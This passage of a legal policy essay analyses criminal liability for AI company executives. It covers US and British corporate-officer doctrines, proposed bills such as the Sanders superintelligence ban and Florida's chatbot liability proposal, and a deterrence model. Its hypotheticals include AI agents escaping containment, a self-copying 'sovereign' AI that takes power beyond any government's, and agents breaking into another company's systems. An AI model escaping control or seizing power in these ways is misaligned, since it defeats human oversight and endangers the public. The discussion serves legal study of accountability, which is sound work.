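US food and drug law reaches executives much more directly. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and mislabelled drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) without any proof that he had known about the shipments. The majority held that the offence covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction, but declined to define who had such a share. According to UNODC, the United Nations' crime office, Dotterweich received only 60 days' probation and a $500 fine on each of three counts, with two of the fines suspended.

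Three decades later the court made the test clearer in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late the next year its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's legal vice-president, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with the problem. In March 1972 the inspectors found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on all five counts and he was fined $50 for each.

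The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They didn't have to show that he took part in it or knew about it. The majority allowed a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent the violation. An officer has to produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power.

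Park had argued that the head of such a large company has to delegate. The majority answered that the Philadelphia letter had warned him his system of delegation was failing, and that mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation in Baltimore. It added that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a president could still deal with basic hygiene in 16 warehouses.

Prosecutors seldom use this responsible corporate officer doctrine against the heads of drug companies, but they win when they do. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) found 13 prosecutions of drug and device executives since 2000. Eleven defendants pleaded guilty, and juries convicted the other two. In 10 of the 13 cases, prosecutors alleged that the executive was personally involved or complicit, though the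 doctrine requires neither. They seem to use it mainly to make it easier to convict people they already think are culpable.

The prison sentences are short. Shaun Thaxter, the former chief executive of the drug company Indivior, got six months for a misdemeanour over the marketing of an opioid treatment, according to Ropes & Gray's *CEO Sentenced to Six Months in Prison After Park Doctrine Plea* (2020). Jack DeCoster, who owned the egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, got three months each after a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill.

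The doctrine would probably not apply to the chief executive in the example. It depends on an underlying offence that requires no awareness of wrongdoing, and no such federal offence covers the release of an AI model, unless perhaps the company sold the model as a medical device. If Congress made it a misdemeanour to release an agent that fails a specified containment test, she could be convicted with or without the memo. The defence of powerlessness would hardly help her, because she could have refused to approve the release.

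### British offences for directors and senior managers

Many British statutes extend a company's offence to any director or manager who consented to it, connived at it or let it happen through neglect. Consent and connivance require the director to have known about it, while neglect requires only that he failed to do something that was part of his job. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 contains such a clause, with a maximum of two years in prison. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords upheld a managing director's conviction and £75,000 fine after a dumper truck overturned and killed its driver. The judges reasoned that if a director controlled the circumstances that created a risk, a court can readily infer that he neglected his duty.

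Prosecutors use this clause regularly, mostly against the heads of small firms, who are often closely involved in the work. Many of those convicted get fines or suspended sentences. In the example, prosecutors would first have to show that the AI company itself had committed an offence. They could rely on an employer's duty to protect the public, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks created by how it runs its business. No court appears to have considered whether this duty covers the release of an AI agent. If a court accepted that it does, her approval would be good evidence of consent.

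After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament created a harsher offence for senior bankers, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a senior manager took or agreed to a decision, or failed to take steps to stop it, while aware that it might cause the bank to fail. They must also prove that the manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of someone in that position, and that the decision did cause the bank to fail. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted since the offence took effect in 2016, which is unsurprising because it applies only if a bank has failed. A similar offence for AI companies would fit the chief executive in the example well, because she made the decision personally and knew the risk, but it would apply only after a disaster.

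Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering its demand for information. If the company then fails to comply and the manager hasn't taken all reasonable steps to prevent that, the manager commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to defy certain orders about protecting children, and officers are also guilty if the crime involves their consent, connivance or neglect. No court appears to have convicted a senior manager under either provision.

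The chief executive would not breach these rules by approving the release. She could be prosecuted if her company ran a service that the Act covers, Ofcom demanded the safety memo, and she was the named manager who let the company withhold it. Naming the manager in advance greatly reduces the problem of many hands, since prosecutors no longer have to work out whose job it was to answer the demand.

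### Signed certificates and workplace deaths

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also assigns responsibility to particular people in advance. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that its periodic financial reports comply with securities law and fairly present its finances. Anyone who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet these requirements can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

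Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under this provision. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to crimes in the company's accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. One of the five, Weston Smith, had admitted to a false certification and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Convictions of chief executives for false certification remain rare, and prosecutors usually charge ordinary fraud as well. Besides the signature, prosecutors have to prove that the leader knew the report was wrong. The leader in the example would be at risk only if her company was listed and its report was misleading about something that mattered to its finances, perhaps by describing an escape as a remote possibility after three had occurred in testing.

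Several Australian states punish negligence that causes a death at work much more severely. Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences there as a policy adviser, notes that company officers can face up to 25 years in prison. So far the defendants have mostly run small businesses, and no court appears to have convicted the head of a large company. Jeffrey Owen, for example, owned a motor-repair firm in Queensland and was using a forklift when its load fell and killed a friend. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months.

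The offence in Victoria can cover the death of a member of the public, so prosecutors there might try to apply it to the hospital patients' deaths if the AI company did business in the state. They would have to persuade a court that the release breached the company's safety duties and that the chief executive's own negligence caused the deaths. The memo would help them, but they wouldn't have to prove that she had thought about the risk.

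### If the facts were different

Suppose a vice-president had kept the memo to himself. Charges of reckless manslaughter, or under a law like the one for bankers, would probably fail because the chief executive was unaware of the danger. Wilful blindness would apply if she had told the safety team to keep bad results out of her inbox, but not if she was merely busy. Prosecutors could still use the offences based on neglect, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine if a suitable law existed. They would ask why a company that builds powerful agents had no reliable way of getting such a memo to the person who approved releases. Offences that require awareness give executives a reason to ask fewer questions, and offences based on neglect largely remove it.

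Now suppose she read the memo and recommended a delay, but the board voted to release the model. The directors who had read the memo would become the main suspects. Each might say his vote made no difference because the others would have outvoted him. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected that argument in 1990, in a case about a leather spray that had made customers seriously ill. The company's managers had met to discuss the reports and decided not to recall the spray. The court held that none of them could escape liability by saying the others would have blocked a recall.

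A chief executive who objects to her board's decision to release a model would be much safer refusing to carry it out. If she released it knowing the risk, the board's instruction would not excuse her, though it might reduce her sentence. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, she could argue that she was powerless, and the board minutes recording her objection would be her best evidence. The same minutes would help prosecutors prove what the directors knew.

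Finally, suppose the company had let an AI system read the test results and decide when to release a model, and the system released the agent despite the memo. The AI system has no guilty mind in law, and Slabe points out that it is neither an employee nor a senior manager, so the usual rules for attributing a crime to a company don't apply. If the company has committed no offence, a director cannot have consented to one. Health and safety law would be an exception, because the company's offence there requires no guilty mind.

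Prosecutors would then have to examine the earlier human decision to let the AI system control releases. If the chief executive knew that the system had failed to act on warnings before, they could argue that she was reckless to keep relying on it. Park's trust in his subordinates stopped being a good defence once he learned that delegating to them wasn't working. A leader who gives the decision to an AI system with a good record, and keeps a person who can overrule it, would be much harder to convict.

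### Whether it is fair to imprison someone for what others did

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes close to strict liability, and critics think it unjust to imprison people on that basis. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, wrote that "guilt is personal" and that courts should not lightly extend it to someone with no evil intention or awareness of wrongdoing. A prison sentence is also a public statement that the prisoner has done something wrong, which is false if the president of a food company was careful and rats got in anyway.

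The reply is that the law punishes the officer for her own failure to prevent a violation when she had both the duty and the power to do so. The majority in *Park* noted that executives take these positions voluntarily, while customers cannot inspect the food. An executive can find out what is happening in her company, improve its systems or turn the job down. If she could not have prevented the violation, she has a defence.

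Lawyers disagree about how much fault the doctrine requires. Greenberg and Brotman read *Park* as making an executive strictly liable for an employee's crime. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Park*, thought the majority had described negligence but approved jury instructions that amounted to "You must find the defendant guilty if you conclude that he is guilty."

In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the DeCosters' sentences and also treated an officer's liability as a matter of his own negligence. The DeCosters had not known that the eggs they shipped were contaminated, but they had known of repeated positive tests on their hens and barns, and the trial judge found that they knew employees had bribed an inspector. They were much less careful than the executives critics worry about, so the case does little to show whether a blameless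 executive could be imprisoned.

The Constitution limits how severely legislatures can punish executives without proof of fault. The Eighth Circuit accepted an offence that required no such proof partly because it was a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, which the court considered a relatively small penalty. It contrasted this with another appeals court's ruling that a felony conviction and up to two years in prison were too much. So a law that could send an AI executive to prison for ten years would probably have to require proof of fault.

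Federal policy has also turned against strict liability. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prioritise prosecuting people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, also subjects any new strict-liability offence an agency proposes to extra review. It exempts national security functions, as Faegre Drinker's *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes* notes, which might leave room for some AI rules. The order doesn't stop Congress or the states from creating such offences.

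The argument that executives are responsible because they had the power to prevent harm is harder to apply to AI than to food. Park could have hired better exterminators, and the standard for a clean warehouse was well understood, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a capable agent will stay where its developer puts it. The chief executive of an AI company can always prevent a harmful release by releasing nothing, so a law that ignored fault could punish her for failing to solve a problem that no one has solved. People who want to slow the whole industry may welcome that pressure. A fairer law would base liability on whether she took the available precautions and acted on warnings. The executive who approved a release the day after reading the memo would have trouble meeting that standard.

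## New offences proposed for AI developers and their leaders

Legislators and scholars have proposed new crimes for AI developers. The proposals differ most in whether they punish a dangerous act or the harm it causes. They also differ in whether they punish the company or its leaders, and in the state of mind required for conviction.

In one hypothetical case, a chief executive orders her company's largest training run yet. Her safety team warns her that the system meant to catch escaping agents won't work for another two months, but she starts the run anyway. The model never tries to escape, and nobody is hurt. In another, a different company releases a sovereign, Bostrom's term for an AI that pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. It copies itself onto computers around the world, and by the time anyone tries to switch it off, it has more power than any government.

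### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced models until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

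The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". The later wording is narrower, so a model that equalled a competent office worker at most desk jobs might meet only the first definition.

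Both versions have an alternative test, which a model meets if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The autonomous sovereign in the second case would meet it easily. Both versions only summarise the Act, and a court would apply its actual wording.

The pause covers models that are not superintelligent, so it needs a different kind of threshold, which the bill reportedly sets at 10^25 operations of training computation. Ten thousand H100s, a standard AI chip in 2023, would take roughly a month to perform that many operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the leading developers passed it long ago.

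Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Act would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. "Certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law could face up to 20 years in prison. "Decisionmakers" presumably means chief executives and others with authority over a model, and not most of the engineers who carry out their orders. An unaffiliated individual could be someone who builds or shares a forbidden model without working for any company.

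Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, and the ban on superintelligence would hardly work if prosecutors had to prove knowledge. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so a leader could nearly always deny knowing that a run would produce superintelligence. She would be reckless, however, if her staff told her that it might and she went ahead without a good reason. The distinction matters less for the pause, because companies plan and pay for their computation in advance, and a chief executive would almost certainly know that her largest run would exceed the threshold.

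Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because the AI offence would carry a shorter sentence and be easier to prove. Under US law, anyone who knowingly helps to make an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently stops it from doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. This matters because dissolving a company doesn't destroy its models, and whoever bought the weights from the liquidator could continue the work. The new department could also order an owner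 to disconnect a model from the internet, modify it or disable it.

The chief executive in the first case could go to prison under this Act even though her run hurt nobody. If the run took place during the pause, prosecutors would have to prove that it exceeded the threshold and that she was at least reckless about whether it did. They wouldn't need the safety team's warning to convict her, although it would probably lengthen her sentence. In the second case, the crime would begin when the company started developing the sovereign, perhaps a year before its release. If investigators found out in time, they could arrest the leaders and shut down the computers while only one copy existed.

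The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their word. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Some industry staff also support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

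The bill is unlikely to become law soon. It never left committee in the autumn, and it lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes that month. Even if the November elections increased its support there, President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI and will be in office until January 2029. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

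An earlier and milder Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. A summary on Congress Docket, a site that tracks bills, gives a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A company that expected to earn billions of dollars from a model might treat a minimum fine of $365 million a year as a business expense, but a chief executive can't treat a prison sentence that way. The fine also wouldn't apply to the harmless training run, because training a model isn't deploying it.

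### Florida's proposal on crimes that chatbots assist

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products "aid or abet" crimes. Any company that owned, controlled or distributed the product could be liable. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, he would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* lists the penalties as fines, restitution to victims, court-ordered oversight and suspension from doing business in Florida. Uthmeier plans to ask the legislature to pass the law in its session beginning in March 2027.

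The main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting is that nobody at the company appears to have wanted the crime to succeed. The proposal would remove that obstacle, since a chatbot's part in the crime could be enough to make the company guilty. Uthmeier defends this by arguing that a chatbot is more than an instrument. MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026) quotes his statement that "AI is not a silent tool." He described a chatbot choosing the time and place of a crime and taking someone through the plan.

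The offence's reach is unclear. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release full legislative language when he announced the bill. Since a chatbot has no state of mind in law, the bill would have to define what it means for one to take part in a crime. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which garden plants are poisonous, gets an accurate answer and uses it to kill his wife. If the accurate answer is enough for liability, the company is guilty of providing information available in any gardening book. If prosecutors must also prove that the company knew its chatbot was helping would-be poisoners and did nothing, the offence is much narrower and fairer.

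The announced penalties do not include prison. Uthmeier acknowledged that you "can't lock up a company behind bars", and said his office was looking into how far executives were involved in chatbots' behaviour and how much they knew about the crimes, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). Under the proposal as announced, a leader would lose money only through her shares and bonus.

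The Florida offence would not cover the harmless training run, because no crime resulted from it. The autonomous sovereign might commit many crimes in Florida, but suspending its developer's business there would not bring it back under control.

### Making a company answer for its AI

Slabe, the former policy adviser who worked on Australia's workplace manslaughter laws, proposes a failure-to-prevent offence. If a company's AI caused harm, the company would be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone in the company had a guilty mind, which would avoid both the problem of many hands and the problem that the AI has no mind.

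Britain already uses this design against bribery and fraud. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment firm, tried this defence in 2018 after a manager paid bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. The company argued that a firm of about 30 people working in one open-plan office didn't need elaborate rules, but the jury convicted it. By then Skansen had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

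Reasonable precautions are harder to define for an AI developer than for a building firm, because no known precaution is certain to contain an AI agent. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may feel that whatever the company did was too little. The bribery law deals with a milder version of this problem by requiring the government to publish guidance on adequate procedures. A regulator could do the same for AI, for instance by advising developers to test a sandbox before putting an agent in it and to stop a test when monitoring fails. Companies would then have a reason to follow the guidance before anything went wrong, because they would need records of their compliance as evidence.

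In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's crimes under the ordinary rules on employees. He argues that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by replacing people with software.

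Applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, this would treat OpenAI much like a firm whose security tester broke into another company while trying to finish his assignment. The agents were running on OpenAI's behalf, in a test it hoped to learn from. Prosecutors would still need to show that the agents had something equivalent to an intention to get in. They could point to the agents' plans and messages, but a court would have to decide whether those are evidence of a state of mind or just text that a program produced. OpenAI might also argue that the agents stopped counting as its employees once it lost control of them. A court should reject that argument, because accepting it would reward developers for containing their models badly.

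Under the control test, copies of an open-weight model would count as employees of whoever ran them, because the developer has no control over what those copies do. Diamantis's rule would therefore put more pressure on companies that sell access to their models than on those that give the weights away. A law meant to slow the spread of dangerous models would need a separate offence for publishing them. In 2024, Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of AI, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

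Slabe's offence and Diamantis's rule would both make the company guilty. Its leaders could be punished only indirectly, for instance under a clause like those in British law that punish directors who consent to a company's offence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, would make leaders liable directly. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that developers be strictly liable in civil law for harm done by AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases.

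Under Aguirre's plan, leaders could return their company to ordinary fault-based liability by building models that are weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong evidence that a model is safe. He only sketches the criminal part and doesn't define the offence, but the plan would give leaders a clear incentive to build something like an oracle instead of an autonomous sovereign.

### Narrower offences, and bills that would protect developers

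Several bills would create crimes covering particular kinds of chatbot or model. The GUARD Act, another proposal by Hawley and Blumenthal from 2025, would impose criminal fines of up to $100,000 for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it might solicit sexual conduct from children or encourage suicide. This is a conduct offence, so prosecutors would not need to show that a child was harmed. A fine of that size would be minor for a frontier developer, though a conviction might be more serious.

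A Tennessee bill from December 2025 would have made it a felony, normally punishable by at least 15 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide. As introduced, it applied the same penalty to training an AI to provide emotional support in open-ended conversation, which covers much of what people already use chatbots for.

The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A conduct offence like this can forbid a type of model without catching many innocent ones, because almost nobody builds such a model by accident. General-purpose frontier models would be much harder to prohibit this way, because their developers want nearly all of the abilities that make them dangerous.

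Other bills would protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would, as introduced, shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. If the shield applied to criminal cases, prosecutors could still charge recklessness, but they could not use offences based on negligence against a developer that had published its documents. The shield would also block Slabe's proposed offence, at least for critical harms, because that offence requires no proof of recklessness.

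The table compares the main proposals and applies them to the training run that hurt nobody.

| Proposal | What triggers liability | Who is punished | Mental element | Does it cover the harmless run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Conduct: building, deploying, acquiring or distributing a forbidden model | Leaders, other individuals and companies | Recklessness, for prison | Yes, during the pause and above the threshold |
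| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Conduct: deploying without federal testing | Whoever deploys the model | Apparently none | No |
| Florida's proposal | A crime that the AI aided | Companies | Not yet specified | No |
| Slabe's offence | Harm | Companies | None, with a defence of reasonable precautions | No |
| Diamantis's rule | Whatever the existing offence punishes | Companies | The AI's, treated as an employee's | Only if the AI commits a crime during the run |
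| Aguirre's plan | Mainly harm | Companies, and leaders personally | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct, for leaders | Probably not |

### Punishment after an irreversible disaster

A harm offence is no use against the autonomous sovereign, because there may be no working court left to enforce it. Suppose a leader believes that releasing her model has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control. Under a harm offence, she commits a crime only if that happens, and then nobody would be in a position to arrest her. She therefore risks no punishment, even if Congress raises the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

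A conduct offence makes the release itself a crime, so prosecutors can charge the executive in the 90% of cases in which the courts survive. If they then had an even chance of convicting her, and the usual sentence was ten years, she would face an average of four and a half years in prison (0.9 × 0.5 × 10). She would also have committed earlier offences by training the model, which gives the state a chance to stop her before the release.

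Prosecutors couldn't make up for the limits of an offence that requires harm by charging an AI company's leader with attempt. Attempt generally requires an intention to cause the harm, and hardly any leader intends to lose control of her model. A leader who hopes that a sovereign AI will obey her has even less to fear from an offence that requires harm, because if she is right, she may end up with power over the courts.

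Harm offences are still useful for smaller disasters. If a developer's agent shuts down a hospital's network, the courts will still function, and prosecuting the developer's leader might make other leaders more careful with models that could do something worse. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a related idea for civil law. When a developer causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let juries award punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked. A criminal court could likewise give a longer sentence for a near miss. But this works only if a near miss comes first, and the first sovereign might escape without any useful warning beforehand.

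A reckless endangerment offence avoids the timing problem, and the law doesn't have to specify which models are forbidden. But prosecutors must prove the size of the risk in every trial, and experts disagree about it. Under a conduct offence like the one in the Sanders bill, Congress decides once that a kind of model is too dangerous, and the jury only has to decide whether the defendant built one.

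### Defining the forbidden model

A new offence works only if its definition is clear enough to convict on. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and a court can strike down a law so vague that prosecutors decide for themselves what it covers.

Under the sponsors' definition of superintelligence, two honest experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it was legal. The definition compares a model with "human" performance, which could mean that of an average adult, the best specialist in each field or a whole research institute. It also requires counting domains, and people can divide intellectual work into domains in many ways. TechRadar points out that computers have exceeded human abilities at some specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide how broad that advantage must be before a model is forbidden.

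The test of whether a model could disempower humanity is vague in a different way, because a jury would have to imagine something that had never happened. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that required judges to estimate the risk posed by an imaginary typical version of a crime. It added that juries may still judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. Prosecutors would argue that a model is real and that experts can test whether it can copy itself, hide from its operators and take over other computers. The defence would reply that a model could pass those tests and still be far from able to overthrow a government.

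The phrase "easily be modified" in the first summary is less of a problem than it looks, because federal law already treats a gun as a machine gun if someone can readily restore it to automatic fire, and courts have applied that rule. But in *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a gun's owner knew about the features that made it a machine gun. A leader might plausibly say that she did not know how much a few weeks of extra training would add to her model. The Sanders bill requires only recklessness, so she could be convicted if she had seen a warning, but not if the possibility had never occurred to her.

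The sponsors' plan answers the vagueness objection with the new department. Its officials would review models and write rules, with advice from a board of AI experts, so developers could ask about a doubtful model before building it. Courts have accepted similar arrangements. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, with criminal penalties for anyone who made them. The department could likewise publish a list of forbidden capabilities and the tests for each. The companies' old promises also weaken the objection. A developer that promised to stop when a model became too dangerous can't easily claim that nobody could recognise such a model, although it might say it had meant to use its own tests.

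A threshold of 10^25 operations is far clearer. Engineers can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, and a jury could convict on the evidence of a computing bill and the absence of a licence. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. The threshold would catch a large but harmless model and miss a small one trained specifically to attack computer networks. As training methods improve, the same amount of computation will also produce more capable models.

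The two kinds of definition therefore work better together. Most prosecutions would rely on the threshold, including that of the chief executive in the first case. The definition of superintelligence would serve mainly against a developer that had stayed under the threshold and still built a superintelligent system. Congress could draft the law so that the clearer offence would survive if a court struck down the vaguer one.

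### Useful models and innocent people

Even a clearly defined offence can forbid too much. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the Sanders bill a profound mistake in a statement published on the day of the announcement. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, and lower costs for American families (ITIF, 2026). If he is right, some people will die of diseases that a forbidden model would have helped to cure.

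According to TechRadar, Sanders acknowledges that AI is valuable in research and healthcare but argues that the danger is serious enough to act on now. He allows that the experts' fears may be misplaced. His argument is a reasonable case for a temporary pause, since a cure that arrives two years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. The case for a permanent ban is weaker because, unless Congress repealed it, the ban would still apply after researchers had learned to control superintelligence.

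Some of the bill's other restrictions might be too broad as well. Casar said it would immediately halt several dangerous capabilities, including AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans". Programmers at AI companies already use models to write much of their code, so a company would need to know how much of the work a person must still do. A chief executive who could face 20 years in prison might forbid even harmless uses. The bill would also need an exemption for researchers who give a model a dangerous ability to learn how to remove it.

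Florida's proposal has a similar problem with the word "distribute". App stores distribute chatbots, and so do sites like Hugging Face, which host models made by others. Neither has much influence over what a chatbot tells a murderer. The reference to practical control suggests Uthmeier is mainly interested in companies that design and run the systems, and a careful bill could limit the offence to them.

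### Whether federal law would override the states

Federal pre-emption is the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. It could block Florida's proposal but not the Sanders bill, which would itself be federal law. A House bill from September 2025, Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), might pre-empt Florida's proposal because it would impose a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models in interstate commerce. The bill has not advanced beyond referral to committees.

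President Trump has tried to achieve something similar without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that only Congress can pre-empt state legislation, not an executive order. He was right that the order can't do this by itself, but the task force could still persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal one or interferes too much with interstate commerce.

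Criminal laws may have a better chance of surviving federal preemption than other state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that exempted laws carrying criminal penalties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. If a future Congress passed one with the same exemption, states that wanted to restrain developers would have a reason to create crimes rather than civil penalties. Even without the exemption, Florida could still prosecute under its ordinary accomplice law, which applies to everyone and is much harder to describe as a restriction on AI.

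## Whether the threat of prison would change leaders' decisions

Even if prosecutors could convict a leader, she might decide that the risk was worth taking. In economists' simple model of that choice, a threat deters someone when the probability of punishment, multiplied by the harm it would do her, is greater than what she expects to gain from the crime. Durlauf and Nagin's version multiplies the probability of punishment by the length of the sentence to get the expected sentence, so a 10% chance of five years in prison counts as six months. Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of the probability, so even a real threat won't deter her if she doesn't believe it.

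### A worked example

Suppose a chief executive wants to start a training run two months before the system for catching escaping agents is ready, and a new law makes this a crime. Waiting would cost her $50 million in lost share value and prestige, and she would pay $40 million to avoid each year in prison. These figures are invented. The table shows her expected cost from prison, and she waits only if it is above $50 million.

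| Her estimate of the chance of prison | One-year sentence | Five-year sentence | 20-year sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.8 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| 10% | $4 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| 30% | $12 million | $60 million | $240 million |

A five-year sentence deters the executive only if she puts her chance of prison above 25% (50 ÷ (5 × 40)), while for a 20-year sentence about 6% is enough. In the model, quadrupling the sentence deters her as much as quadrupling the probability of prison, and lengthening sentences is much cheaper for legislators than hiring investigators.

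An executive who commits a crime goes to prison only if investigators discover it, prosecutors charge her, a jury convicts her and a judge chooses prison. If the chances of those steps are 80%, 30%, 75% and 50%, the overall chance is 9%.

Past cases suggest that the head of a large company is unlikely to go to prison for the company's crimes. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, counted 306 agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which US federal prosecutors settled a criminal case with a company without convicting it. In about two-thirds of them, prosecutors charged no individual. In the rest, they charged 414 people, most of them middle managers and 26 of them chief executives. They convicted 308 of the 414, and judges sent 128 to jail for an average of 40 months.

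If those 26 chief executives ran 26 different companies and went to jail as often as the other defendants, then a chief executive whose company made one of these agreements had about a 2.6% chance of jail and an expected sentence of about a month. Avoiding that expected sentence would be worth $3.5 million to the chief executive in the example. The estimate is crude. Many of the 306 chief executives had probably committed no crime, so someone who personally gave an unlawful order would face a higher risk. But the figures also leave out every company that investigators never caught, which makes the risk look higher than it was.

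An executive would have to fear the disgrace of arrest as well as prison. Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and their standing with family and friends, whatever sentence follows, and that this may hurt more than the official punishment. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of facing charges and would pay $150 million to avoid the disgrace, the disgrace adds $30 million to the expected cost of the crime.

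### Why prison differs from a fine

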